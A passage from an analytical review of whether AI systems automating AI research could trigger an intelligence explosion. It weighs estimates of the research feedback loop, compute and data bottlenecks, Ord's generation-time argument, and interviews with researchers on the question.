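| 3-fold | Labour, a third of research effort | 1.0 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 10-fold | All research effort | 2.1 | 0.56 | 1.2 |
| 10-fold | Labour, a third of research effort | 2.1 | 0.19 | 0.4 |

Only the third row passes the threshold, and it combines the faster rate of software progress with the least realistic reading of the survey. This supports Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that the loop doesn't yet sustain itself. But the strongest loop in the table is six times as strong as the weakest, so the calculation gives little idea of how far away the threshold is.

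Naam estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' main figure implies that it would have to be slightly less than twice as strong. The second row of the table, where the loop is about five times too weak, is at the optimistic end of Naam's range. Much of the disagreement could therefore come from different assumptions about how much of AI research depends on labour.

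Naam expects AI to improve itself without human help at some point. But he thinks a runaway loop would need a major conceptual breakthrough, because automated researchers would still face diminishing returns. In terms of the equation, he accepts that s could rise to 1 but doubts that r is above 1.

All these figures describe the recent past, and s is probably rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The 9% is also an average since early 2025, so the latest models may add more per point.

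The 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff estimated in October is three times the figure from March. At 15% per point, output would take about eight points to triple. So if Anthropic's best model in October was fewer than eight points ahead of Mythos Preview, the most recent gains would have passed the threshold by these estimates. But METR considered the October answers very weak evidence, so the result is a reason to measure the effect properly and should not be taken as a sign that automated research is already accelerating itself.

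Companies are also devoting more resources to automated research. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The company must find the agents useful, but the increase also means that it is putting more resources into each month of research. If progress doesn't speed up by as much, r will be lower than estimates based on past data.

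Better models could also speed up progress through economic loops, by bringing in revenue that pays for more chips and data, which help produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues show that the software and economic loops together could sustain an acceleration even if the software loop were too weak by itself. They left the economic loops out of their main estimate because those loops work more slowly.

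### Losses as the workforce grows

The equation treats λ as fixed, but λ may fall as the workforce grows. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects this and calls the result "lossy self-improvement". He thinks more of the work will be repetition as developers add agents and computing power.

Lambert describes a researcher who first uses AI to complete lines of code and then has three or four agents working on different parts of a problem. Each step helps a great deal. Some people could direct 30 or 40 agents, but very few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks every day. He expects AI systems that manage other agents to have the same problem.

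The limit on tasks is partly a limit on human attention, which a company could ease by running as many AI managers as it needed. Lambert's other reason, that agents based on the same model tend to have similar ideas, is stronger. In Chan and colleagues' accelerating case, this overlap wouldn't have to be extreme to stop the acceleration. It would only have to lower λ from 1.40 to 1, so that doubling the number of agents only doubled the rate of progress.

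Lambert also thinks the research AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can work on reducing a model's prediction errors because the task gives it a single number to improve, but users may not find the resulting model more helpful. He estimates that in the later stages of training, more than 90% of the difficulty is in gaining the last 1 to 3% of performance without making the model worse at other things. The best researchers get many separate improvements to work together.

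Lambert mentions AutoML, a field that tried to automate the design of neural networks. It attracted great excitement while he was a doctoral student between 2017 and 2022, but never changed how he worked. This is a weak precedent, since today's agents can write new code and run whole projects. Lambert too expects language models to do more than AutoML did, but not enough to replace top researchers soon.

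Cunningham and colleagues show how narrow automation could produce a "growth spurt" that fades. Suppose training a model has two steps that each use 50 units of computing power. AI cuts the computing power needed for the first step by a factor of 100 but can't improve the second. The total falls from 100 units to 50.5, slightly less than a twofold improvement. Progress may look explosive while AI is improving the first step, but then stalls unless AI learns to improve the second.

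Some steps also have limited room for improvement. If a piece of code uses half of a chip's capacity, research can make it at most twice as fast on that chip.

Automated research could also speed up AI progress without improving most of what people want from AI. Cunningham and colleagues think that in the near term AI is more likely to improve rapidly in areas where a computer can check the answers, such as software and mathematics, than to improve everywhere at once. But they add that a narrow system might discover a much better way for AI to learn, which could quickly spread the progress to other areas.

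### What Anthropic's speed-up shows

AI progress can speed up without AI causing the speedup. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past results on four measures of AI ability and checked which curve best predicted results left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, but Epoch AI attributes it to reasoning models, which human researchers developed before AI was writing much of the code at leading companies.

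Anthropic's releases in early 2026 looked more like the start of a feedback loop. Claude Opus 4.6 came out less than three months after Claude Opus 4.5, and Claude Mythos Preview followed two months later. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought Anthropic might be driving an acceleration but that it was too early to tell. Three releases are too few to establish a trend, especially since companies choose when to release their models.

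METR estimated that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace in a year, mostly because of its own AI. This is better evidence because METR tried to separate AI's contribution from everything else. The estimate is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' finding that the loop doesn't sustain itself.

Leading AI companies have roughly tripled their research inputs every year, while software has improved at a fairly steady rate. The extra people and chips therefore only just offset the rising difficulty of research. Suppose this was also true of Anthropic over the past year, and that AI doubled the pace on top of that. Without new staff or chips, the company would have lost the threefold increase in inputs, and its pace would have been about two-thirds of the previous year's, even with AI's help.

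For the loop to sustain itself without new people and chips, AI would have had to provide a speed-up of about three times, the top of METR's plausible range. At the bottom of the range, 1.3 times, progress would have slowed to less than half its earlier pace. METR's central estimate therefore fits a strong loop that still needs new people and chips. The example is simplified, since it credits AI with the whole speed-up and Anthropic may have grown faster or more slowly than other companies.

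METR disagrees with Anthropic's August risk report about the size of the acceleration, perhaps partly because the two address different questions. If AI caused two-thirds of a doubling in pace and other sources caused the rest, AI alone made research about 1.6 times as fast. One fast year also doesn't show that the pace will last. A company that looked for a lasting twofold speed-up caused by AI could therefore find none, even if METR's central estimate was right.

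At the top of METR's range, AI would contribute a factor of slightly more than two to the speed-up, and the two conclusions would be harder to reconcile. Because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders cannot tell which case is closer to the truth.

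## Evidence on compute, data and time as limits

Most estimates of whether automated research would accelerate assume that chips, data and waiting times won't hold it back. A shortage of chips for experiments is the limit most likely to stop a software intelligence explosion, but the first attempt to measure how strong this limit is produced two opposite results. A shortage of data would probably delay and slow an explosion but not stop it. The time each round of research takes limits the speed of progress, though that limit could be far above today's pace.

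### How far thinking can replace experiments

Suppose an AI company suddenly has a hundred times as many researchers but no extra chips. If the researchers can compensate by choosing experiments more carefully and running smaller ones, research speeds up enormously. But if every idea needs a large test, most of the new researchers spend their time waiting for chips.

In economics, the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how well one input can replace another. If wages double relative to the price of computing and σ is 2, companies use four times as much computing per employee. If σ is 0, they keep the ratio as it was, because neither input can do the other's job. Two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

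Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine research computing (K) and research labour (L) into total research effort (F) with a standard formula:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ (gamma) is the weight on computing, between 0 and 1. The table shows the formula's results when labour grows and computing stays the same, with γ set to 0.5 for illustration.

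| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Research effort with 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times | about 3,200 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2.00 times |
| 0.1 | 1.08 times | 1.08 times |

Adding labour cannot raise research effort past a certain limit when σ is below 1, but there is no such limit when σ is 1 or higher. If σ is above 1, progress on a fixed stock of chips explodes if and only if the returns to research effort, r, exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, extra labour adds less to research effort, so r must be higher for progress to explode.

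If σ is below 1, software progress could explode only if each proportional improvement were easier to find than the last. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because it would mean that a fixed team of human researchers could cause an explosion without AI.

### Two answers from the same data

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They checked how compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute.

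The estimate of σ based on total research computing was 2.58. As computing became cheaper, the companies used far more of it per employee, which suggests that computing and labour are good substitutes.

Their other estimate is based on the number of near-frontier experiments, which are close in size to the company's largest training runs. Suppose a company has a third as much computing for research as for training. If an experiment has to be as big as the training run, the company can run only a third of one. If its researchers can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size, it can run about 333. This method gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers can't replace these experiments at all.

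The two answers differ because training runs grew so quickly. A unit of computing became much cheaper relative to wages, but the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. Over the same period, the companies spent a growing share of their money on computing. If the price is measured per unit, this looks like substitution of computing for labor as computing got cheaper. If it is measured per experiment, the companies look dependent on computing, because they spent more on it even as it got more expensive.

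Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. As a result, the number of frontier-sized experiments never changes in their data, and they warn that the estimate based on that number could be badly wrong. Their staff numbers also include people who work on operations and products.

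The more favourable estimate is also less certain than it looks. With data from 2020 onwards, σ falls to 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could easily be below 1. A different way of calculating computing prices gives an estimate of 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar to the main one, but whether σ is above or below 1 determines whether research effort has a ceiling. The estimate based on frontier experiments stays near or below zero in all their checks, but this consistency is weak evidence if the assumed ratio is wrong.

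### Whether experiments must grow with the models

The dispute over chips therefore depends on whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. Experiments on speeding up code can stay small, but ideas that may fail on larger models, such as the supervision method that Anthropic's agents developed, need larger experiments as models grow.

Better algorithms alone don't remove this problem. An algorithm that gets twice as much out of every chip makes experiments twice as powerful, but it does the same for the full-sized model the experiments are meant to imitate. Researchers would have to get better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones. Whitfill and Wu treat that skill as fixed. If AI systems could keep improving it, the same chips would support a growing number of useful experiments, and the ceiling would keep rising.

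Some methods also help only at scale, as the Transformer's growing advantage over an older design suggests. Tom Davidson, a researcher who thinks an explosion is likely enough to prepare for, discusses this problem in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). He suggests that algorithmic progress might be only half as fast if training runs stopped growing, which would halve r. Forethought's 2025 central estimate of r was 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Halving these figures gives 0.6, with a range from 0.2 to 1.8. Davidson rejects most other arguments of this kind, but he concedes that this effect could "very plausibly" block a software explosion.

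METR estimates that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent speed-up, which suggests that extra labour is useful now. This doesn't settle whether compute will limit progress later. Computing has been growing faster than staff numbers, at least at OpenAI, so researchers may currently be the scarcer input. If so, AI labour would help a great deal until experiments became scarce, and the company might not notice this limit before reaching it.

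A shortage of chips could therefore stop a software explosion. Research might still speed up first, but with a σ of 0.5 and the weights in the table, research effort would be limited to twice its original level.

### The case that data will run short

AI companies can generate training data in fields where a computer can check the answers. In mathematics, for example, a model can produce a huge number of problems and solutions, and the company can train the next model on those that pass the check. Transformer reported in July 2026 that companies were also spending billions of dollars a year on data from outside, and that by some guesses they used about 20% of their computing to generate their own data.

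Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, told Transformer that the need for data will definitely slow an intelligence explosion. AI research requires many skills that people learn through experience, such as designing experiments, coordinating dozens of projects and running enormous computing clusters. Much of that knowledge has never been written down, and some depends on studies nobody has done. A more efficient learner would get more out of existing records, but it would still have no data on what people haven't recorded or studied.

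Reed illustrates this with the chipmaker TSMC. Even if every employee wore a camera, described what they were doing and answered an AI system's questions, he thinks collecting enough data to begin training would take months. The first attempt would fail, in his view, and developers would then have to work out how to use this new kind of data. He expects delays like these to add several years.

Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds reinforcement learning environments (simulated tasks on which models practise) for several leading AI companies. He told Transformer that a lack of human experts severely limits this work, and that anyone who tries to go too quickly will "just produce slop". One of his projects trains models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. To build realistic tasks, the company needs people who are very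 good at such attacks, and few are available to hire.

McIntyre has first-hand knowledge of the problem, but he also sells the product he describes as scarce, and he acknowledges that the situation could change. He describes how companies make data with human experts today, which is weaker evidence of what they could do with millions of automated researchers.

### Davidson's reply

In September, Davidson answered four versions of the data objection. The simplest is that AI would need millions of examples of every job. He replied that an explosion would first produce a much more efficient way of learning, so that AI would need no more examples than a person does. People often doubt this because trained networks cope badly with unfamiliar tasks, but Davidson distinguishes a trained network from the method that trained it. The method behind AlphaZero produced networks that mastered chess and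 Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go.

This is a good answer about what would happen after an explosion, but it doesn't show that one would start. It assumes that automated researchers can discover the new method, and Reed thinks they would be bad at finding new paradigms. Davidson accepts that a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research. Companies have plenty of code to train on but few records of good research judgement. If skills learned through reinforcement learning don't carry over well to other tasks, companies may need to build practice tasks for most parts of a researcher's job. Davidson and Reed therefore disagree less about the period before an explosion than their conclusions suggest.

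A second objection is that AI has improved by training on exponentially more data, which can't continue. Davidson points out that better software achieves the same ability with less compute and less data. Researchers can also run more experiments without more data, because they can reuse the same dataset. This reply is convincing for a software explosion, which depends on improving efficiency rather than on larger datasets.

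Data quality is a harder problem. Companies have improved their data by filtering out bad material and paying experts for good examples. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its systems to learn from. Once AI surpassed the best experts, it could no longer improve by copying them. It would have to produce better examples itself, by thinking for longer or by setting itself difficult problems whose answers it could verify.

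Davidson admits that much of the measured algorithmic progress may come from better data. If so, forecasts of an explosion, including his own, have been too aggressive. But in many areas the data is already close to the standard of the best experts. If progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the effect of better data is probably small.

His last problem, the "paradigm tax", concerns techniques that AI invents. Today's models understand the Transformer because they have read millions of articles, tutorials and programs about it. A technique an AI invented last week would have no such literature. AI might therefore match human researchers on existing methods, invent better ones, and then fall behind people again because it understood its own inventions poorly.

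AI systems could write the missing tutorials, but models learn slowly from a few documents and often learn less from AI-written text than from human writing. Companies might therefore avoid promising techniques that their models couldn't use well. Low sample efficiency, which sceptics of current models emphasise, would then hold back the loop even after AI had matched human researchers.

Davidson argues that the quality problem and the paradigm tax would lengthen every step by about the same proportion, so progress would still accelerate. For example, if three successive doublings of software quality would have taken 4.5, 3.4 and 2.6 months, and each takes 50% longer, they take 6.8, 5.1 and 3.9 months, each still shorter than the last. He would be surprised if data problems made an explosion take more than twice as long.

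The calculation holds only if the handicap stays constant. Each doubling in this example takes about 24% less time than the one before, so if the handicap grew by about a third with every step, progress would stop accelerating. The handicap might grow if good examples became harder to make as AI moved further beyond human ability, especially where no program could check them. Nobody has measured whether this happens. A slowdown is more likely than a halt, because companies can already use reinforcement learning to produce data better than any expert's in some fields.

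### Fields that need laboratories or customers

AlphaZero learned chess in four hours by playing against itself, but an AI system can't practise most jobs that way. Dwarkesh Patel, who expects rapid progress in AI research, suspects that models will need "mind-stretching amounts" of examples from human experts in every field.

Davidson expects a better learning method to solve most of this problem. If a thousand people in each occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras, AI would have more than 300 years of experience in each one within four months. He guesses that in competitive industries, AI would learn to automate most work within a year of a software explosion.

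He supports this with cases where a learning method developed for one purpose worked for another. The Transformer was developed to process text but also handles images, sound and robot control. Human brains evolved for hunting and gathering, yet people use them for string theory. The brain is a weaker example than it seems, because evolution shaped it in the physical world and people later applied it to abstract problems. A method developed in a data centre would have to transfer from abstract problems to the physical world.

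Davidson proposes that developers test for this by developing a learning method on mathematics and code, then seeing whether it can also master a complicated video game, specialist accounting software and an old government computer system. Success across these tasks would be encouraging, but only a trial in the physical world would settle the question.

Recordings also can't show results that haven't happened yet, such as whether a treatment helps patients live longer or whether a business keeps its customers. Cameras would give AI a great deal of experience quickly, but they wouldn't speed up the slowest feedback, which is often the most important.

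Companies might also refuse to share their data for fear of helping competitors. Davidson thinks AI developers could offer them very large sums, or train a model that only one company can use. He accepts that staff may resist being replaced and that managers may not trust the developer to keep to the agreement.

These obstacles would delay AI's effects on medicine, business and government much more than they would slow an explosion inside an AI company, which can learn from its own records.

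### When a tenth of the work cannot speed up

Suppose a cycle of research takes 100 days, and ten of those days are spent on a process that nobody can shorten. The table shows what happens as AI speeds up the other 90 days of work.

| Speed-up of the other 90 days | Length of the whole cycle | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 days | None |
| 10 times | 19 days | 5.3 times |
| 100 times | 10.9 days | 9.2 times |
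| Without limit | 10 days | 10 times |

If a tenth of the research cycle takes a fixed amount of time, the whole cycle can go at most ten times faster, however capable the researchers become. At that speed, a year would still bring a decade's progress, which would be an intelligence explosion by the pace definition. If half the cycle were fixed, research could at most double its speed.

It is uncertain how much of the time spent on AI research can't be shortened. Training a leading model takes months, but fine-tuning an existing one is much faster. Forethought gives a theoretical maximum of about a hundred times the recent pace, with effective training compute doubling roughly every day instead of every three months. To go that fast, a company could spend no more than 1% of its research cycle on processes it couldn't shorten.

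Extra researchers also can't speed up steps that have to happen one after another, which Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises as a reason for delay. Estimates of r from past research could easily miss this limit, because no company has had millions of researchers working at once.

### Growth with and without an asymptote

The standard growth equation for AI research treats improvement as continuous, as if every small discovery immediately made all the automated researchers slightly better. In the accelerating case that Chan and colleagues describe, the equation predicts that capability will grow without limit as a particular date approaches. The ninth doubling takes about two weeks, much less than the time needed to train a new leading model.

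Ord examines what changes when improvement happens in rounds. He calls the time taken by each round the generation time and writes it as T₁ for the first round, T₂ for the second and so on. The gain in capability from each round is ΔA₁, ΔA₂ and so on. He proves that growth has a vertical asymptote if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite time.
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit.

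Any finite number of finite gains adds up to a finite total, so capability can become infinite by a given date only if infinitely many rounds happen before it. This requires the generation time to fall towards zero fast enough that the total time for all the rounds stays finite. The table shows how long different numbers of rounds take if the first lasts 12 months.

| Rounds completed | Each round takes half as long as the last | The *n*th round takes 12/*n* months | Each round takes half as long, but never less than a month |
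|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.0 months | 35 months | 28.5 months |
| 100 | 24.0 months | 62 months | 118.5 months |
| 1,000 | 24.0 months | 90 months | 1,018.5 months |

Infinitely many rounds of improvement fit into a finite time if each round takes half as long as the one before, with no minimum length. They don't if the *n*th round takes 12/*n* months, because the total time then grows without limit, even though the rounds become arbitrarily short. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a halving loop in 1985. If AIs working as researchers could double the speed of computers in two years, they would then think twice as fast and manage the next doubling in one year, the one after in six months, and so on, so computer speed would become infinite after four years. Ord thinks rounds are very unlikely to keep getting shorter like this, because most kinds of improvement take some minimum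 time.

The size of the gains therefore hardly matters for an asymptote, where capability becomes infinite at a finite date. Adding one point to capability each round is enough if the rounds shorten quickly enough, but no rate of improvement is enough if every round takes a year. Suppose capability starts at 10 and each year's system squares the previous level, giving 100, then 10,000, then 100 million. Capability grows faster than any exponential but is still finite on every date.

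Ord thinks researchers have neglected growth of this kind, which is faster than exponential but has no asymptote. The usual growth equation raises capability to a fixed power, and with that form all growth faster than exponential leads to an asymptote. A slightly different equation doesn't:

dA/dt = A log A

Growth might be faster than exponential without having a vertical asymptote if each researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of the total number of researchers, for example because they learned a little from one another. In continuous equations, only a narrow range of cases falls between exponential growth and growth with a vertical asymptote. But if rounds have a minimum length, growth that is faster than exponential never has a vertical asymptote.

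Ord finds a less extreme outcome quite plausible. AI shortens the rounds for a while, so growth gets faster. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much steeper exponential, then levels off as AI approaches some ceiling. Suppose each round doubles capability, and AI cuts the length of a round from a year to a minimum of one month. The growth rate would then stop rising, but capability would double 12 times a year instead of once.

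Ord's result is therefore a strong argument against infinite growth but a weak one against an intelligence explosion. He warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up could be dangerous, because society would face ten years' worth of advances every year.

It also makes an explosion harder to forecast. Ord shows that a measure of AI capability could grow by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and continue that pattern forever without an asymptote, even though someone using the standard equation would predict one. He suggests governments might require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for training new models from scratch and for reinforcement learning.

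### Whether AI could widen the limits

People who expect an explosion also reply that AI could ease these limits. In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill estimate how much the feedback loops in software, chip design and chip production could each contribute.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that progress would accelerate through this loop alone | Room for improvement before physical limits |
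|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months to train a new model | About 50% | About a trillion times |
| Chip design | Many months to adapt factories and print new chips | About 65% | About a million times |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | About 80% | About 100,000 times, using energy captured on Earth |

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill think the slower loops are more likely to make progress accelerate. They cite historical data in which each doubling of hardware research was followed by about five doublings in the computing power that a dollar buys. The return from robots that build and run chip factories would be smaller, but they think it is more likely to be enough for acceleration. Twice as many robots can build twice as many new ones, as long as materials don't run short, and any improvement in the robots would then make progress accelerate. They put the chance of acceleration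 at about 90% if all three loops work together.

These percentages are rough judgements that leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles. The hardware figure covers all research inputs, including equipment, so the return on thinking alone would be lower. The loops would probably also start years apart. Much of the knowledge of how to make chips passes from experienced engineers to their apprentices, and hardware experiments have to happen in the physical world, so AI companies would face the shortage of data that Reed describes.

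A shortage of chips might delay an intelligence explosion by years without preventing it. If extra labour can't replace experiments, a software explosion would stall, but AI that helped to produce more chips would make more experiments possible. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe a scenario without a software explosion, which they find fairly plausible. In it, progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and gradually accelerates as AI takes over chip design and production, until capabilities double within months or less.

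*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines several feedback loops in one economic model. Progress in one area of research makes research in other areas more productive, and a richer economy pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if none of them could do so alone. Cunningham and colleagues test today's loop using a model with a single research sector, and they list separate sectors for software, hardware and data as future work.

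In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about their model, Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating 13% of tasks in every part of the economy would be enough for explosive growth. Automation has the largest effect in hardware research, where automating a task moves the economy about ten times as far toward an explosion as automating a task in the production of ordinary goods and services. In another simulation, where AI does all software research and 5% of the work elsewhere, growth becomes infinite within six years.

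The low threshold depends on the assumption that the outputs of different tasks can replace one another fairly well, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1. This rules out the ceiling that appears when σ is lower. If people remained essential for some tasks, extra AI workers would add less and less, and growth would gradually slow. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important. They show that growth could still explode if AI took over new tasks fast enough, but how fast it will do so is disputed.

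Davidson and colleagues note that if the loops are only just above the threshold for an explosion, many decades could pass before growth became extreme. The six-year figure leaves out bottlenecks, and by Ord's argument growth couldn't become infinite while a new chip factory took years to build. The simulation is better evidence that several modest loops can reinforce one another than that an explosion would arrive by a particular date.

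## How researchers divide among the positions

AI researchers disagree about whether current models could start an intelligence explosion, and about how much waiting times and limited supplies of chips and data would slow one. Nobody knows how many researchers hold each of the three positions, because the best-known surveys don't include the question. The closest evidence is 25 interviews with researchers from 2025. Most interviewees thought AI could improve itself, but many doubted that the improvement would be explosive. Interviewees at the leading companies saw fewer obstacles than academics did.

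### Twenty-five interviews

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers to an interview, and 25 (14%) agreed. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The team found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. Seven of the 25 worked at a leading AI company, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

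People who write about self-improving AI, or agree to spend an hour discussing it, probably take the idea more seriously than most researchers do. Field and colleagues tried to correct for this by asking participants to recommend people who disagreed with them. Even so, a sample like this can't show what share of researchers holds any given view, and they don't claim it does.

The classification of the answers is also uncertain. Field worked out the themes alone, and Claude sorted the participants into categories for the charts. With groups this small, one or two mistakes could change a pattern.

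Of the 25 participants, two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, while 16 expressed doubts about explosive growth on technical grounds. At least 14 therefore doubted explosive growth without clearly dismissing recursive self-improvement.

Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) omits this doubt. It reports that all but two of the experts said automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. Field and colleagues reported a weaker finding, that 23 participants were comfortable discussing an explosion, or at least speculating about one, as if it were the natural consequence of automating AI research. The other two disliked the term.

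The wording of the question may also have affected the answers. Field and colleagues print two versions of the definition they gave participants, one ending in "exponential growth in AI capabilities" and the other in "explosive growth in AI capabilities beyond our comprehension". Someone could easily expect the first kind of growth and doubt the second.

### Fitting the answers to the positions

Most of the company researchers thought gradual improvements would lead to automated AI research by a fairly clear path. Academics' views varied more, and they more often saw major obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would remove. The table compares these and other findings with the three positions.

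| Finding | Position it fits best | Why it doesn't count that position's supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Most company researchers saw a clear path to automated AI research | Feasible and near | AI could take over the research without progress accelerating |
| Academics more often saw major obstacles | Feasible, but not with current models | Someone who sees an obstacle may not expect an explosion once it is gone |
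| 11 participants named computing power as a limit, and 5 named data | Limited from outside | Some thought companies could solve the computing problem by scaling up |
| 16 participants doubted explosive growth on technical grounds | Either of the last two | The number combines different technical reasons |

The interviewers sometimes asked participants whether they expected language models or a new paradigm to automate AI research. Field and colleagues don't report how many gave each answer, though that count would have been the best way to separate the first two positions.

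Some participants also fit more than one position. A PhD student doubted that current language models could have paradigm-shifting ideas, but expected AI to find much better ways of training models within a year or two. A company researcher saw no limit on progress except perhaps data, which "determines the ceiling of where self-improvement can get you".

Fifteen participants, including both optimists and sceptics, distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought that AI could already produce plenty of ideas but had difficulty telling good ones from bad. Tests by Kirgis and colleagues support this view, because the agents gave up on their best ideas too soon.

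### Why company researchers and academics differ

One explanation is that company researchers are closer to the work. A former company researcher said that people inside remember what models could do two years ago and which arguments against further progress turned out to be false. This is a good reason to trust them about how quickly models are improving, but a weaker reason to trust them about what happens after AI takes over the research, because nobody at any company has seen that yet.

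Selection could produce the same pattern. Some participants said that "deep believers" often leave academia to join the companies. If so, many company researchers agreed with one another before they saw any inside evidence, so their agreement should count for less than the same number of independent opinions.

Incentives affect both groups. Sceptical participants pointed out that AI companies depend on investors and have reason to exaggerate. But a company researcher said academics worry about losing funding if they discuss such scenarios, and a PhD student said they risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

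Academics also remember decades of failed promises about AI, and their culture rewards criticism. A professor in the study said that people who don't criticise seem not to know enough. Yet the same professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, so the culture doesn't determine every academic's views.

The four former company researchers provide a rough test of these explanations. They have seen the work from the inside but no longer have a job at a leading AI company to protect. Their views were mixed, which suggests that seeing the work up close isn't enough to make people confident. But some may have left because they already had doubts, and four people are too few to show which explanation is right.

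Affiliation is a poor guide to what any one researcher thinks. The university researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper with people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Co-authors choose one another, so the author list doesn't show how common their view is at universities or companies.

### Milestones that would change their minds

Field and colleagues also asked participants what evidence would change their minds or show that progress was speeding up. More than a year later, some of the answers can be checked.

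| Milestone | Who suggested it | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A 40-hour time horizon | A company researcher | Reached on METR's test tasks |
| 10,000 lines of correct code | A professor in China | Reached for a mathematical proof, unclear for ordinary software |
| AI trains a model with 7 billion parameters almost alone | A researcher at a non-profit | No clear public case |
| AI finds a new training method that works on a model with 30 billion parameters | A PhD student | Not reached |
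| AI makes researchers ten times as productive | A researcher at a non-profit | Anthropic's staff estimate more than this, but without good evidence |

The company researcher expected the time horizon to double about every four months and thought it might take another five doublings to reach 40 hours, which would have meant spring 2027. METR published its latest measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, so the 40-hour milestone arrived around five months earlier than the researcher expected.

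METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its task times are for someone new to a project, such as a freelancer, so an experienced researcher might finish a task rated at a working week much sooner. According to Faisal, no model reached the required standard on work that depends on judgement.

Naam adds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work. At OpenAI, the horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. The milestone is therefore good evidence that the trend on test tasks has continued, but it only weakly supports the claim that an agent can do a week of a researcher's ordinary work.

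The professor who suggested 10,000 lines of correct code had in mind a model that could rewrite most of PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks. The best evidence comes from mathematics, where Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The proof is written in Lean, which lets a computer check every step. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

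Even the short version is more than seven times the professor's target. But no checker can confirm that a library like PyTorch does everything its users need, so the proof doesn't show whether a model could write one. The first version was also about 230 times as long as the second, and a company would struggle to maintain software written that way.

The non-profit researcher would have accepted a single case of an AI training a model, even if the AI couldn't repeat it reliably. The public evidence still falls short of that standard. OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol helped train a smaller model, but helping is much easier than doing nearly all of the work.

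Models trail people most clearly in developing new training methods. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Volunteers had already been improving the code for almost two years. With up to $10,000 to spend on each run, GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR estimated that people spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain, so they would have gained about 4% with $10,000, though METR considers that estimate very uncertain.

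The project's maintainer considered roughly 70% of the models' ideas usable in principle, but thought many weren't very original. The supervision method that Anthropic's agents found doesn't meet the PhD student's test either, because it did not transfer cleanly to large models. The student expected AI to significantly improve training by autumn 2027 at the latest, so the prediction could still come true.

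The researcher who suggested the tenfold gain also wanted someone to measure directly how much AI helps at a leading company. METR came close to doing this during its 11 weeks at Anthropic. It estimated that progress was 1.3 to 3 times as fast as a year earlier, which is far below tenfold, although this estimate describes the whole company's pace, not its researchers' productivity.

So far, company researchers and academics who expected fast progress on coding have been right, and so have those who thought new research ideas would be the difficult part.

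### What forecasters expect

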